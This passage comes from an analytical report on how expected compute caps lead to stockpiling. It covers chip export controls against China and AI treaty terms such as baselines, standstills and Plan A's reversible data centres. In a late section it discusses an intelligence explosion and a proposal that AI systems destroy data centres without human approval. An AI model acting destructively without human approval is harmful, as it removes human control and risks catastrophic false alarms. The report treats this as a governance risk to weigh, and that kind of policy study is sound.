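| Acid Rain Program, 1995 | Sulphur dioxide | Fuel use in 1985–1987 | 4 years | Slow, plants nearly full | No overall rise in coal use, cleaner coal |
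| Kigali limits in China, 2024 | HFCs | Partly output in 2020–2022 | 3 years to baseline, 7 to freeze | Slow, factories needed | Reports of faster construction |

Longer notice did not reliably produce a larger rush. Power stations had four years' notice and did not burn more coal overall, while landowners in North Carolina needed only months to drain their wetlands. Responses were large where owners could use boats, saws or diggers they already had. The length of notice matters more when owners must build something first, as the refrigerant producers did.

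Whether people act before a limit takes effect also seems to depend on the cost. A pine grown purely for timber is ready to sell at 30 to 35 years, so a landowner who felled older trees early lost little money and could respond even to an uncertain threat of limits. A power station, by contrast, would not have recovered the cost of an expansion from the four extra years of burning cheap coal.

### Which features compute shares

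A training cap most resembles the fishing closures, because developers, like fishing fleets, could use equipment they already have to rush before the limit takes effect. The Phoenix Islands case suggests that established developers would account for most of that rush.

A chip cap would resemble the Kigali limits if its baseline were set in the future, and the Acid Rain Program if its baseline were set in the past. Unfortunately, the Kigali case is the one nobody seems to have measured properly. Power plants did not rush to burn more coal before the Acid Rain Program, but that doesn't show that a past baseline prevents a rush, because the plants had several other reasons not to burn more.

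Chip manufacturers that already sell everything they can make are like power stations running at full capacity. An expected cap could therefore change who owns the chips well before it affects the total number.

Stockpiled chips also lose value, so buying early is cheap only for a company that would have bought soon anyway. The woodpecker study therefore suggests that an uncertain cap on compute would lead to little early buying, mainly by such companies.

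The fishing and coal cases resemble a compute agreement least in how credible the limits are. In each case, one government announced a limit that it could enforce on the owners under its control, and fishing in the Phoenix Islands fell almost to zero after the closure. The United States and China would have to enforce a compute agreement on themselves.

### Private owners and negotiating states

Nearly all of this evidence concerns private owners reacting to a government. A fishing fleet could not improve the terms of the closure by catching more tuna, and a landowner could not bargain over the woodpecker rules. These studies therefore test whether owners act to protect their income, and provide little evidence about brinkmanship between states.

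The Kigali Amendment is the only case in the group that came from talks between states. Negotiators settled its formula for allowances in 2016, so after that China could raise its allowance only through extra output. China ratified the amendment in June 2021, according to IGSD (2024), during the baseline years used to calculate the allowance. Six months later, with one baseline year left, it banned most new HFC capacity. A government that wanted the largest possible allowance would have waited another year to impose the ban. This suggests that the companies had more interest than the state in building capacity to gain quota.

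## What have buyers of AI chips done when they expected restrictions?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips and chipmaking tools Chinese companies may buy. Chinese buyers often knew or guessed that the next restriction was coming, so their purchases are the closest thing to a real-world test of how chip buyers prepare for a limit.

Export controls differ from a treaty because a rival imposes them and offers the buyer no allowance to bargain over. A Chinese company that bought more chips before a ban could not raise any later quota, but it kept the chips that had arrived when it lost access to new ones. In the earlier condition for building more, this means owners may use everything they hold (s = 1), and scarcity makes those chips more valuable. Export controls should therefore cause a bigger rush than most treaties would, except one that granted permanent allowances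 based on past holdings.

### Nvidia chips before October 2023

The U.S. export controls of October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, in China. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800 there, which complied because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that former officials told CSIS, the Washington think tank that published it, that the government knew by December 2022 that these sales defeated the purpose of the controls. The government did not stop the sales until October 2023.

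By August 2023 Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s to arrive in 2023 and the other $4 billion was for 2024, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Inquirer's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023). Data Center Dynamics (2023) attributed the orders to fear of new restrictions, but Nvidia said that internet companies spend billions on data centres every year and often order many months ahead (Qian, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, 2023).

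The US government announced the new rule on 17 October and gave companies 30 days before it took effect. Nvidia tried to deliver some of the 2024 orders within that period, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). But on 23 October, six days after the announcement, the government told Nvidia that the rule already applied to its main AI chips, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023).

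Nvidia's revenue suggests that Chinese buyers stockpiled less than their orders implied. China and the other countries under the new rule had consistently provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue for several quarters. Total data-centre revenue grew from $3.8 billion in the quarter to October 2022 to $14.5 billion a year later. If Chinese companies had increased their purchases much faster than other buyers, their share should have risen. But a moderate rush could still fit within the 20–25% range, since five percentage points of the last quarter's revenue is about $0.7 billion.

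Nvidia was also selling every chip it could get made, so some of the extra Chinese demand may only have added to its backlog of orders. Fortune (2024) reported that China's share fell to a "mid-single-digit percentage" after the rule.

Some stocks of chips look like hoarding only in hindsight. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns the AI developer DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls. Its founder said in 2023 that the fund had always wanted to run larger experiments. The chips became much harder to replace a few months later, but nothing in his account suggests he foresaw this.

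### Chipmaking machines in 2023 and 2024

A country that expects to lose access to foreign chips can also buy the machines to make its own. The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools in October 2022. Japan's controls followed in July 2023, and the Netherlands tightened its own in stages until January 2024.

Chinese customs data show a large increase in imports of chipmaking equipment before the last of these dates. In the third quarter of 2023, China imported $8.75 billion of this equipment, 93% more than a year earlier, and its imports of lithography machines almost quadrupled, according to TechNode (2023). Cao reported imports of $4.3 billion in October 2023, up from $2.4 billion in October 2022.

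The evidence for a rush before Japan's rule is weaker. South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip equipment imports from Japan saw a spike in June* reports that China's imports of chip equipment from Japan rose 41.6% between May and June 2023. But June's total of $804 million was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, so the increase could reflect a slow May.

The growth in China's imports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 depends on which tools are counted. Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* gives $27.4 billion for tools that make integrated circuits, up 46%. Evertiq's *China spent $40bn on chip gear in 2023 to avoid US sanctions* (2024) gives a broader total of almost $40 billion, up only 14%. If the broader total includes the narrower one, imports of the other tools fell by nearly $4 billion. Buyers therefore seem to have concentrated on the machines they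 were most likely to lose access to.

They also seem to have acted well before the allied rules applied. According to TechNode, machines arrive six months to a year after they are ordered, so most of those that arrived in the summer of 2023 would have been ordered by the previous winter. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes Chinese companies placing rush orders for years' worth of equipment whenever Japan and the Netherlands were slower than the United States to impose controls. Some buyers paid Japanese suppliers extra for fast delivery.

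Imports stayed high after the rush, which suggests that buyers had not simply moved purchases forward. The five largest toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment to Chinese firms in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to PYMNTS. Throughout this period, China was building up its own chip industry, much of it to make older kinds of chips that the controls did not cover. Fear of wider controls may also explain part of the continued buying. A US congressional investigation found apparent stockpiling of lithography machines just below the restricted level, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. The drive for self-sufficiency is partly a response to the controls, so it may be impossible to separate the two motives.

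The Chinese chipmaker SMIC stockpiled lithography machines because it expected Dutch controls, but it was still short of other tools. According to CSIS, by December 2024 it had enough lithography machines to make 85,000 advanced wafers a month. It was making about 20,000 a month with its most advanced commercial process. SMIC intended some of the lithography capacity for an older process, but CSIS found that the main obstacle to expansion was a shortage of American tools for other manufacturing steps.

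The memory maker CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on a trade blacklist. It was still not on the list in September 2025, when Patel and colleagues wrote. A government might likewise buy equipment because it expects a compute treaty that is never signed.

### High-bandwidth memory before December 2024

The clearest rush to buy before a deadline was for high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip's processor. Chinese companies, including Huawei and Baidu, began buying more of it from Samsung in early 2024 because they expected a ban, according to Dawn's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024). Asia Times reported that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of that year.

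Bloomberg published the American plan in August. The government announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Buyers therefore had 29 days of official notice and about four months of informal notice.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks of this memory directly, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the compliance date. If the other 4.4 million were spread evenly over the previous eleven months, or 400,000 a month, China bought more than 17 months' worth at that rate in the final month.

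That estimate is uncertain because Patel and colleagues also describe the surge as lasting a quarter. If the 7 million stacks arrived from October to December and the rest over the previous nine months, the monthly rate was still nearly five times higher than before. SemiAnalysis also campaigns for tighter controls, and a large stockpile helps its case. But CSIS heard separately from industry sources that Huawei had stored enough memory for at least a full year of production, so the surge was probably large even if the estimate is too high.

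Samsung could deliver quickly because it had not won orders for this memory from the main Western chip designers. A month is too short to make memory from scratch, so Samsung must already have finished or started making most of the stock. Nvidia had no similar surplus in 2023.

The stockpile delayed Huawei's memory shortage but did not end it. China obtained about 13 million stacks from all suppliers and routes, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Patel and colleagues expected this foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. They forecast that without more, Huawei could make only about 300,000 910Cs in 2026, compared with 805,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2025. Epoch AI still considers memory the main bottleneck and expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

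### The processor dies that Huawei obtained

Huawei also built up a stock of processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The United States had tried to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but it ordered through other companies. One of them, Sophgo, bought about $500 million of wafers, according to SemiAnalysis. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei obtained more than 2 million dies. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million.

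An Ascend 910C needs two dies, and CSIS reports that about three quarters of the assembled chips work. At that rate, CSIS's die count would yield about 750,000 working chips, and Patel and colleagues' count would yield nearly 1.1 million. Huawei used these dies for much of its production in 2024 and 2025.

Unlike the memory purchases, the die orders broke rules that already applied, so they are evidence of evasion and of the value of a stockpile, but not of a rush to buy before a deadline. The two stockpiles were well matched. The 2.9 million dies were enough for 1.45 million chips before losses, and the memory was enough for 1.6 million. If Huawei had had much less of either, it could not have used all of the other.

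### H20 orders before April 2025

After the US export rule of October 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for $12 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, for The Information, that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia chips in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a possible ban. IFP, which wanted the government to block the sales, calculated that this was about 1.3 million chips, more than Nvidia had shipped in all of 2024.

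On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, with no grace period. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s since its quarter began in late January, according to its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). It could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. These amounts total about $15.1 billion, close to the reported orders, which makes Liu's number more credible.

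Not counting any deliveries in early January, buyers had received less than a third of what they ordered. Still, $4.6 billion in about ten weeks is nearly twice the average rate in 2024.

Buyers had reasons to order H20s besides a possible ban. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Fortune, citing Reuters, attributed the surge in orders to demand for DeepSeek's models. Smaller firms in healthcare and education were also buying servers to run them, which fits new demand better than stockpiling by large companies. Buyers may have had both reasons, since a company that needs more chips has more reason to worry about losing its supplier. The order total doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

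| Purchase | Informal warning | Official notice | Before the limit | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | At least two months | 30 days, cut to 6 | 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, including other affected countries | Mid-single-digit share for China |
| Chipmaking tools | Several months | Varied by country | Imports up 93% in the third quarter of 2023 | 2024 sales 66% above 2022 |
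| High-bandwidth memory | About four months | 29 days | About 7 million stacks in the last month or quarter | Legal sales of advanced memory ended |
| H20 | Reports of a possible ban | None | $4.6 billion in about ten weeks | About $8 billion of sales lost in the next quarter |

In each case, buyers seem to have acted on rumours before any official announcement. How much they received depended mainly on the seller. Samsung had spare memory, so Chinese buyers added to their stocks without taking much from other customers. Nvidia's chips were in short supply, and CSIS argues that its sales in China came at the expense of buyers elsewhere, mostly in the United States.

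### A numerical cap that never took effect

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which came closer to a chip cap than any other government measure so far. It limited most countries outside a group of close American allies to importing roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, though approved data-centre operators could get more and small orders did not count towards the limit. Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

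Buyers in these countries had four months to import chips before the limit applied. Some, including those in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, already needed American licences under the 2023 rule. Buyers in India and Malaysia were freer to import chips before the deadline.

There is no clear sign that buyers in the capped countries bought extra chips during the four months. Nvidia (2025) reported that its revenue grew 12% in the quarter from late January to late April, which lay entirely within that period, the same rate as in the quarter before. But total revenue doesn't reveal whether buyers in the capped countries got a larger share of a limited supply, and the loss of H20 sales in April held the total down.

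Nvidia's figures for individual countries don't settle the question either. Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of the quarter's billing, but that isn't clear evidence of a rush. Nvidia said that American customers had placed over 99% of the orders for its most advanced chips billed in Singapore, and that it shipped almost all products billed there to other countries.

In *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (2025), Tom's Hardware suggested that the rule explained the Chinese rush to buy H20s. Its estimate of a fourfold increase compares $16 billion of orders with average quarterly revenue of about $4.3 billion, so it overstates how much more the companies received. DeepSeek's popularity and fear of a separate ban would explain the H20 orders equally well.

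Buyers who disliked the limit still had reasons not to hurry. A new president, who could cancel the rule, took office five days after it was published. Few buyers could build a data centre in four months, and most of the chips they wanted already had other buyers. Because the rule was so short-lived, it is a poor test of the effects of a lasting cap.

### Early moves before domestic rules

The EU AI Act gives developers a reason to release models early. Its duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the European market by then have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to get the extra two years. It would probably have tried to launch a week earlier if it had valued them highly.

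This is only one release, and the duties mostly concern documentation, copyright and safety procedures. A training cap would give developers far more reason to finish before the deadline.

Data-centre developers can have a similar reason to apply early for building permission. Some American states, including Washington and Texas, generally require local officials to judge a project by the rules in force when the developer applied. A developer that expects a local pause on new data centres can therefore apply before deciding whether to build. Because applications cost much less than buildings, applications would probably rise more than construction, just as H20 orders rose more than deliveries. Testing this would require counts of applications in places with and without a pause.

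### Is current spending a response to talk of a cap?

AI companies were rapidly increasing their spending before a compute cap was widely discussed. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, up from $230 billion in 2024, according to IFP. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the quarter to late April 2026, 85% more than a year earlier.

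In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to pace AI development. Stargate had been announced more than a year and a half earlier, and Nvidia's quarter had ended several months earlier, so neither the announcement nor that quarter's revenue can be a response to those calls. Because companies order chips months ahead, any effect on Nvidia's revenue would appear some time after the calls.

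Buyers might have responded to earlier and vaguer talk of limits, but Nvidia's growth isn't good evidence that they did. Its yearly growth rose from 69% in the spring quarter of 2025 to 85% in the same quarter of 2026, but the H20 ban distorts the comparison. If Nvidia had been able to ship the other $2.5 billion of H20s in 2025, growth would have been about 79% in the 2025 quarter and 75% in the 2026 quarter.

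Timing alone is weak evidence that buyers were responding to an expected restriction. Nvidia's data-centre revenue almost quadrupled in the year to October 2023, and the open letter calling for a six-month pause appeared during that year. The letter is an unlikely cause of the growth, which Nvidia attributed to demand for training and running large language models.

Companies have continued to give commercial reasons for buying chips. Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that demand for running finished models was rising sharply. According to CSIS, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said a chip shortage had forced the company to limit use of its GPT-4.5 model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that when training becomes cheaper, companies usually spend the savings on more capable models because such models are so valuable.

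No company or government appears to have said that it was buying chips because it expected a cap. But a buyer stockpiling chips would have little reason to announce it, and the motives behind the Chinese orders of 2023 to 2025 became public mostly through anonymous sources.

Spending and calls for restraint can also rise together without either causing the other. More capable AI attracts customers, so companies buy more chips, and it also makes some people more worried about its dangers. Rapid spending may even lead to calls for restraint, because people who see a race have more reason to ask for limits.

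The export controls did not restrict American companies, so China's share of Nvidia's sales gave at least a rough comparison between restricted and unrestricted buyers. A treaty between the United States and China would limit the largest buyers in both countries at once, leaving few similar companies to compare them with.

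## Which treaty terms remove the reward for building first?

Chip buyers have tended to act on rumours, so negotiators cannot count on surprising them with a limit, but they can write terms that make early chips worth less. A country that builds before a compute treaty may gain a larger allowance, a better fallback if the talks fail, or chips and models that the limits do not cover. No single term removes all these gains. The draft by Scher and colleagues is detailed enough to show how several terms might work together.

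### A baseline from before the talks

If a treaty bases each country's allowance on the chips it held before the talks became public, chips bought during the talks don't raise its allowance. The Acid Rain Program likewise based allowances on fuel use from before the programme was proposed. For compute, the parties would need records good enough to work out how many chips each country held at the earlier date.

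The strongest objection is that chip stocks grow too fast. At the recent world rate of 2.5 times a year, a country would end two years of talks with 6.25 times its baseline. An allowance of 80% of the baseline would then force it to switch off 87% of its chips, and few governments would sign such a treaty.

The parties could instead use the early date to fix each country's share, and settle the total when they sign. Suppose A held 60% of the two countries' chips before the talks and B held 40%. If they later agree on a total of 10 million chips, A gets 6 million and B gets 4 million, however many each has bought since. But the total must not depend on how many chips exist at signature. If it were set at 80% of that number, each chip A added would raise A's own allowance by 0.48 chips.

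Even with an early baseline, chips bought during the talks still help their owner if the talks fail. A country that has bought many could also demand a later baseline as a condition of signing. Jointly announcing the baseline date on the first day of talks would make such a demand harder, because neither side would yet know who would gain from changing it.

### Can a cutoff date start a rush?

A cutoff date set in the future can prompt a rush to build before it. American weapons laboratories hurried to test before the 1958 moratorium, and Chinese companies stocked up on memory before the December 2024 ban. The size of the rush depends on how much notice people get. If the stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, an ordinary month of purchases adds about 8% to it, so a month's notice that doubled deliveries would add roughly another 8%. Leaving the date open through two years of talks could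 allow a much larger buildup.

Setting the baseline date in the past removes the reward for rushing to buy chips, provided buyers believe that the date will hold. They don't need to be very confident. In the earlier example of a chip cap at 80% of a historical baseline, which used invented values, a buyer broke even only if it was at least 83% sure that the baseline date would come after its purchase. Even a one-in-five chance that the announced date would hold is therefore enough to discourage the purchase in that example.

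The same problem arises whenever governments tighten a limit after signing. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the FLOP thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, so developers would get no warning and could not hurry to finish a run first. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

### Allowances that ignore existing stock

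Building compute first does not earn a country a larger allowance if the treaty makes allowances equal, bases them on population or economic output, or auctions them. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, governments auction permits for scarce automation capacity and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend, according to the summary *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*.

A permit auction removes the reward for building early only if old chips need permits too. If a permit costs 25 and only new chips need one, a chip bought before the auctions begin earns its owner 25 more than the same chip bought afterwards. If every chip in use needs a permit, the purchase date makes no difference.

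The leader has the most to lose from equal allowances and might refuse them. A mixed formula would reduce that loss. Suppose two countries hold 80 and 20 chips and agree on a total of 100. If half the total is divided according to past holdings and the other half is split equally, they get 65 and 35, so the leader gives up 15 chips instead of 30. However, the formula also restores half the reward for building that a purely historical rule would give. If the follower adds ten chips before the baseline date and the agreed total stays at 100, its allowance rises by 3.6, compared with 7.3 under the historical rule.

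### What the first declaration must establish

All of these rules depend on an agreed count of existing chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each country would register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

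For a chip cap, the declaration must also establish who controls each chip and which country's allowance it counts towards, since an American company may run a data centre in Malaysia. If the baseline date is before signature, the declaration needs delivery dates too, so that the parties can work back to the stock on that date. Suppose a country declares two million chips at signature, and since the baseline date suppliers have delivered 1.1 million and owners have scrapped 100,000. The baseline stock was then one million.

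The allowance rule also affects what kind of misreporting inspectors should look for. Countries have a reason to declare too many chips under a historical baseline and too few under an equal cap. Manufacturers' sales records would help inspectors check for both.

The more missing chips the parties can tolerate, the less complete their count has to be. If they could accept one million missing H100-equivalents, they would have had to account for about 93% of the world's stock in January 2026. With the stock of 280 million implied for the deal in *AI 2040*, they would have to account for 99.6%. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, also makes the point that the count has to be more complete as the stock grows. An early declaration is therefore useful even if the limits come years later.

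Researchers have some confidence that inspectors could do this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that many agreements could be verified without speculative new technology. The report assesses what is technically possible, though, and the two governments would still have to let the inspectors in.

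### Old chips

A treaty that covered only new chips would reward whoever had the most old ones. Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, would send both existing and new chips to audited data centres, according to *Introducing Plan A*. Critics of tracking old chips argue that new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

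Their draft starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and the quickest to complete a banned run.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registration | Time for the smallest such cluster to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Over 16 | Two years | Two years |

The times assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic used in earlier examples. Each deadline roughly matches the time the smallest cluster in its row would need to finish a banned run. The schedule comes from an appendix and conflicts with the main text, which gives countries 120 days to register and gather all clusters above the limit. A country that followed the appendix would be in breach of the main text by the fifth month, so negotiators would have to choose between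 them.

Owners would keep their chips and could still run finished models. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Existing chips would therefore lose only the value of the training they could no longer do. Countries that signed could also keep buying new chips, so they would have little need to stock up before signing.

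Two clauses could restore the reward for building first. One would make factories stop producing AI chips until inspectors could track their output, which might cause a temporary shortage. Under the other, the United States and China would limit yearly production to replacements for ageing chips and a modest expansion. If the replacements went to the owners of the ageing chips, anyone who had built a large stock early could maintain it permanently. Distributing new chips by auction or by a fixed formula would prevent this.

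### Old models

A developer might also try to finish a very large training run just before the treaty starts. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues would limit further training of a model that predates the treaty to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. The owner of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP could add only one ten-thousandth of the original training compute. Scher and colleagues don't specify in the draft's definitions whether successive rounds of further training count together, so negotiators would have to settle this in a final text.

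This rule reduces the reward for a last-minute training run but does not remove it, because people may still use the finished model. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above their 10²⁴ limit in mid-2025. They consider a ban on using such models impractical because developers have published many of these models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can run a copy.

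That argument is weaker for models whose weights remain private, which may well include those from the largest last-minute training runs. Negotiators could apply an early baseline here too, by forbidding the use of any private model that exceeds the limit and finished training after the talks began. To enforce this, inspectors would have to check which models a data centre runs. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring the use of existing models to be harder than detecting the training of new ones.

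### A standstill while talks continue

A standstill is the most direct way to stop countries from improving their outside options while they negotiate, but its terms must specify exactly what has to stop. A halt on training runs alone would leave countries free to keep adding chips, and Plan A has this gap. According to *Executive summary*, an outside account of the plan, countries would declare their compute, pause all new training, and resume only after long negotiations.

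The staged introduction in Scher and colleagues' draft has no halt on chips either. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and start tracking chips. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and data centres, and notify each other before large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and the limits would apply only after that. Scher and colleagues present this as one possible path, not a recommendation.

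These stages would produce good records for an early baseline, but they would also give both countries a long warning period in which they could build freely. The countries could add a standstill on chip deliveries as soon as they could count each other's chips.

A standstill would be expensive. At Nvidia's revenue in the spring quarter of 2026, a six-month halt could delay as much as $163 billion of that company's sales alone. A standstill could also replace the treaty it was meant to prepare for. In Fearon's model, talks last longer when waiting harms the parties less, and a standstill reduces that harm. A short term that both sides had to renew would keep some of the pressure to reach a deal, though buyers might rush to take deliveries whenever renewal looked doubtful.

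The country in the lead could also stop first. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040*, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic, and estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone.

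A unilateral halt on adding chips would be less risky than one on training. If the United States had ten times China's compute and stopped adding more, China would need about two and a half years to catch up, even if its stock grew 2.5-fold each year.

### A treaty that waits for a warning sign

Governments that reject a limit today might accept one that starts only when agreed warning signs appear. They would then settle the allowances before either side had built more compute to improve its own allowance. In the worked example based on Beccherle and Tirole's model, countries that sign early build 6 units of capacity each instead of 8. But the treaty must already contain the baseline and the allowances, because a promise to negotiate once a sign appears would still reward building first.

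The signs would have to be measurable, and neither side should be able to decide alone whether they had appeared. IFP has proposed a similar mechanism, outside any treaty, for pacing automated AI research. If the research passed a threshold, policy would encourage developers to move resources into applications of AI or into making further automation safer. Treaty negotiators could use a measure of this kind, or capability tests that both countries ran.

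Scher and colleagues oppose delaying a pause, because nobody can reliably predict when models will become dangerous. Signs of danger might appear only after someone had trained a dangerous model. Inspectors would then have to control how people used finished models, which is more intrusive than controlling training. Chips would also have spread to more places by then.

The developer that first sees a sign may also prefer not to report it. Setting a latest start date in the treaty would help, because the limits would then begin by that date even if nobody reported anything. Negotiators could also set the trigger well below the level they consider dangerous. But the lower they set it, the more the treaty resembles the immediate limit that governments had rejected.

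### Long terms and compensation

A long agreement postpones the next round of bargaining, which reduces the hold-up problem that discourages countries from preparing for a treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement has no end date. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, so it could not use the treaty years to build up and then race. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers may fail, as they did when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

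Fearon's model suggests that countries would bargain harder over permanent terms. Governments would also have to lower the training cap as algorithms improved, and each revision could reopen the dispute. An automatic rule would avoid most of these disputes. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. The cap could fall at the same rate unless both countries agreed otherwise, though it would be too strict if research slowed.

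Compensation could make the limits easier for owners to accept. The draft suggests that governments could buy chips, or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. But generous payments also make building less risky. In the earlier example, the buyer cancelled its order because of a 30% chance of losing a chip's later earnings. If it expected the government to replace those earnings, it would place the order. Governments could avoid this by compensating owners only for chips they held on the baseline date.

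Paying owners does not solve hold-up between governments, but the parties could address it by rewarding preparation directly. For example, they could grant a slightly larger allowance for chips that already had approved inspection equipment.

### Compute that countries destroy if the deal fails

Plan A lets compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, the extra compute would let developers use safer but less efficient methods. But if the deal collapsed, countries would race with far more compute than they had when they signed.

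The plan is therefore designed to make the growth reversible. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily reach them. If the deal failed, the owner would destroy its data centres as it withdrew. Each country could also hold switches that disabled the other's chips. Both would keep a reserve, called "cold storage", in proportion to what they had before the deal. One of the plan's co-authors estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years.

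Reversible compute removes the reward for building after the deal is signed, because the new chips would not survive a breakdown of the deal, but it still rewards building before signing. If China held 8 of the world's 100 units of compute and doubled its stock before signing while no one else added any, its share of the reserve would rise from 8% to about 15%. The reserve therefore needs an early baseline as much as an ordinary allowance does.

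Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the compute added under Plan A could make a failed deal more dangerous than no deal. He is concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve themselves faster and faster. Under the plan, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

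These speeds are probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some research has to wait for results no matter how much compute is available. If a tenth of the year were spent waiting (an invented share), the explosion would take about seven weeks in 2033 and five in 2040. Governments would have more time to respond, but still much less than a year.

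Davidson also doubts that the threat of destruction would work. Inspectors might detect a violation too late, and the violator might defend its data centres. Above all, the other country might choose not to act, because it would lose its own data centres too, and both countries would have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding. If the reserves equalled the stocks before the deal, destroying the data centres in 2033 would remove about 99% of the world's compute. He suggests programming AI systems to destroy the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation, but a false alarm could then set off the destruction.

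Séb Krier would prefer to stop building data centres and chip factories first, and let software improve slowly. Governments could later allow more hardware if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy existing hardware. He accepts that progress through software may be less safe and is more likely to leak, and he isn't sure which plan is better. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls his criticism constructive.

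Davidson's alternative, like any freeze on new chips, would give people who expected it a reason to buy beforehand, so it would need an early baseline or little notice.

### Whether the leader would sign

A historical baseline protects a country's lead, while Plan A gradually gives much of it away. In figures Davidson quotes, the United States would have 80% of the world's compute before the deal and 35% in 2040, while China's share would rise from 8% to 20%. He worries that China would be in a much stronger position if the deal then failed and nobody destroyed anything, and he would prefer a version that better preserved the present balance.

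The reserve is meant to reassure the leader, the United States, which would again have ten times China's compute after a breakdown. But China's compute would fall from 57% of the American total to 10%, so China would have less reason to carry out the destruction and its threat to do so would be less credible.

Both countries may object to depending so heavily on a rival. A critic in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* points out that each would gain the power to cripple the other's economy, but would have its own crippled in return. A government could reasonably refuse to sign for that reason, even if it liked the limits.

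A leading country that fears a race may sign if the terms favor it. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a country with an 80% chance of winning would accept terms about 8% better than equality. If it thought a race carried no risk of catastrophe, it would ask for 20% more.
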